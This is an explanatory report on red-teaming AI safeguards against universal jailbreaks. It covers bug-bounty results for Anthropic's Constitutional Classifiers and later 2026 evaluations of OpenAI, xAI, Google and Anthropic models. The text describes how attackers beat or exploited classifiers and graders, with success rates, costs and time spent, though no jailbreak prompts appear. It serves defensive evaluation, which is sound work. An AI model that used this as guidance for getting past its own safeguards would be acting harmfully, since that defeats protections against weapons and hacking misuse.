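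Of the 405 people invited to attack the system over two months, 183 were counted as active. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Each could earn up to $15,000 for obtaining answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer passed if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards.

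None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but four passed on the most resistant question and more than 30 on the easiest. By the test's criteria, the system was vulnerable on each question, but thousands of hours of work produced no single jailbreak that worked on all ten.

How large a gap this shows between per-input and universal vulnerability depends on the standard. Nine reports passed on more than six questions, which might satisfy the Institute's definition. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report passed on more than five. They also concluded that the best attackers had mainly exploited the scoring instead of beating the classifiers, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than they looked. Some of the per-question successes may therefore not be real jailbreaks. One report seemed to pass on every question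 because a software error let text through after a classifier had flagged it.

The system was robust, but it also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7 percent. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95 percent of attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone.

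Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a public contest held in February 2025. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded for five days, and then four entrants got all eight answers. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak. It called a second entrant's jailbreak borderline, partly because the attacker had to change it substantially for some questions. The other two used several individual jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, an account by HackerOne, which runs the bounty platform.

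Two entrants jailbroke the system on every question without a universal jailbreak, while another found a universal jailbreak for the same system. If the contest had ended a day or two earlier, its results would have suggested that no universal jailbreak existed. Anthropic notes that the contest was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told entrants at once whether an answer was good enough, and because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

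### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further red teaming of the earlier design and compares it with three replacements. The first, an exchange classifier, evaluates each reply together with the request that produced it. The second screens every exchange with a low-compute classifier and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the low-compute first stage is a probe that uses the model's own activations, and the second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

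In the table, a high-risk jailbreak gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and a universal one gets it to answer all eight. Compute is shown relative to the earlier design.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
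| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The four universal jailbreaks against the earlier design took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own reports, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. The final version withstood more than 1,700 hours of attack. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1 percent to the computation needed to run a large model. Resistance to universal jailbreaks therefore doesn't have to come from refusing a large share of harmless requests, as it may have in the first prototype.

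The zeros in the table are weak evidence that the final version stops universal jailbreaks better than the earlier design did. At the earlier design's rate of four in 695,000 attempts, one would expect 1.1 universal jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, there is a 32 percent chance of finding none, so the final version's result could easily be luck.

For the two-stage system, the same calculation gives a chance of only 4 percent, so the absence of universal jailbreaks in its bounty programme looks like a real improvement. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The defence made universal jailbreaks rarer or harder to find but didn't eliminate them. The comparison is rough because the systems protected different Claude models and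 Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards partway through.

A jailbreak can also succeed on every request and still make the answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks using graduate-level science questions, on which Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 percent. Its score fell to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other, and this variation suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less. Whether such an attack counts as universal depends on how much detail and accuracy the judge demands.

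### Results from 2026

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the technology news site The Decoder reported that it needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute couldn't verify the final version.

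The pattern continued with GPT-5.6 in July. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in each of several rounds of testing before launch, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the safety policy and live access to the classifiers' results. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI writes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and that it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources.

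OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak barely affected the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10 percent of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI calls this jailbreak universal because the same attack applies to many tasks, although its initial 10 percent success rate is far below FAR.AI's threshold of 75 percent.

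Later that month, FAR.AI published its own comparison of four leading models. It broke known attacks into components, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the models. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was under $300 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested cost $58 to develop. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

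The results for GPT-5.6 show that failing to find a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. The Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, and FAR.AI found none a few weeks later. OpenAI's repairs, the Institute's inside access and the skill of its experts may each explain part of the difference. FAR.AI says its result is "not a certificate of safety". It tested only a selection of attacks, and for some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as its automated method did.

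OpenAI reports a further improvement in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these figures are averages over many attacks, and the average could still be 91.5 percent if one prompt worked on every request and nearly all the others failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a harder test, in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies and the model passes only if it resists all of a fixed number of attempts. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test, but the score still doesn't distinguish one attack that works on many requests from many attacks that work on one request each.
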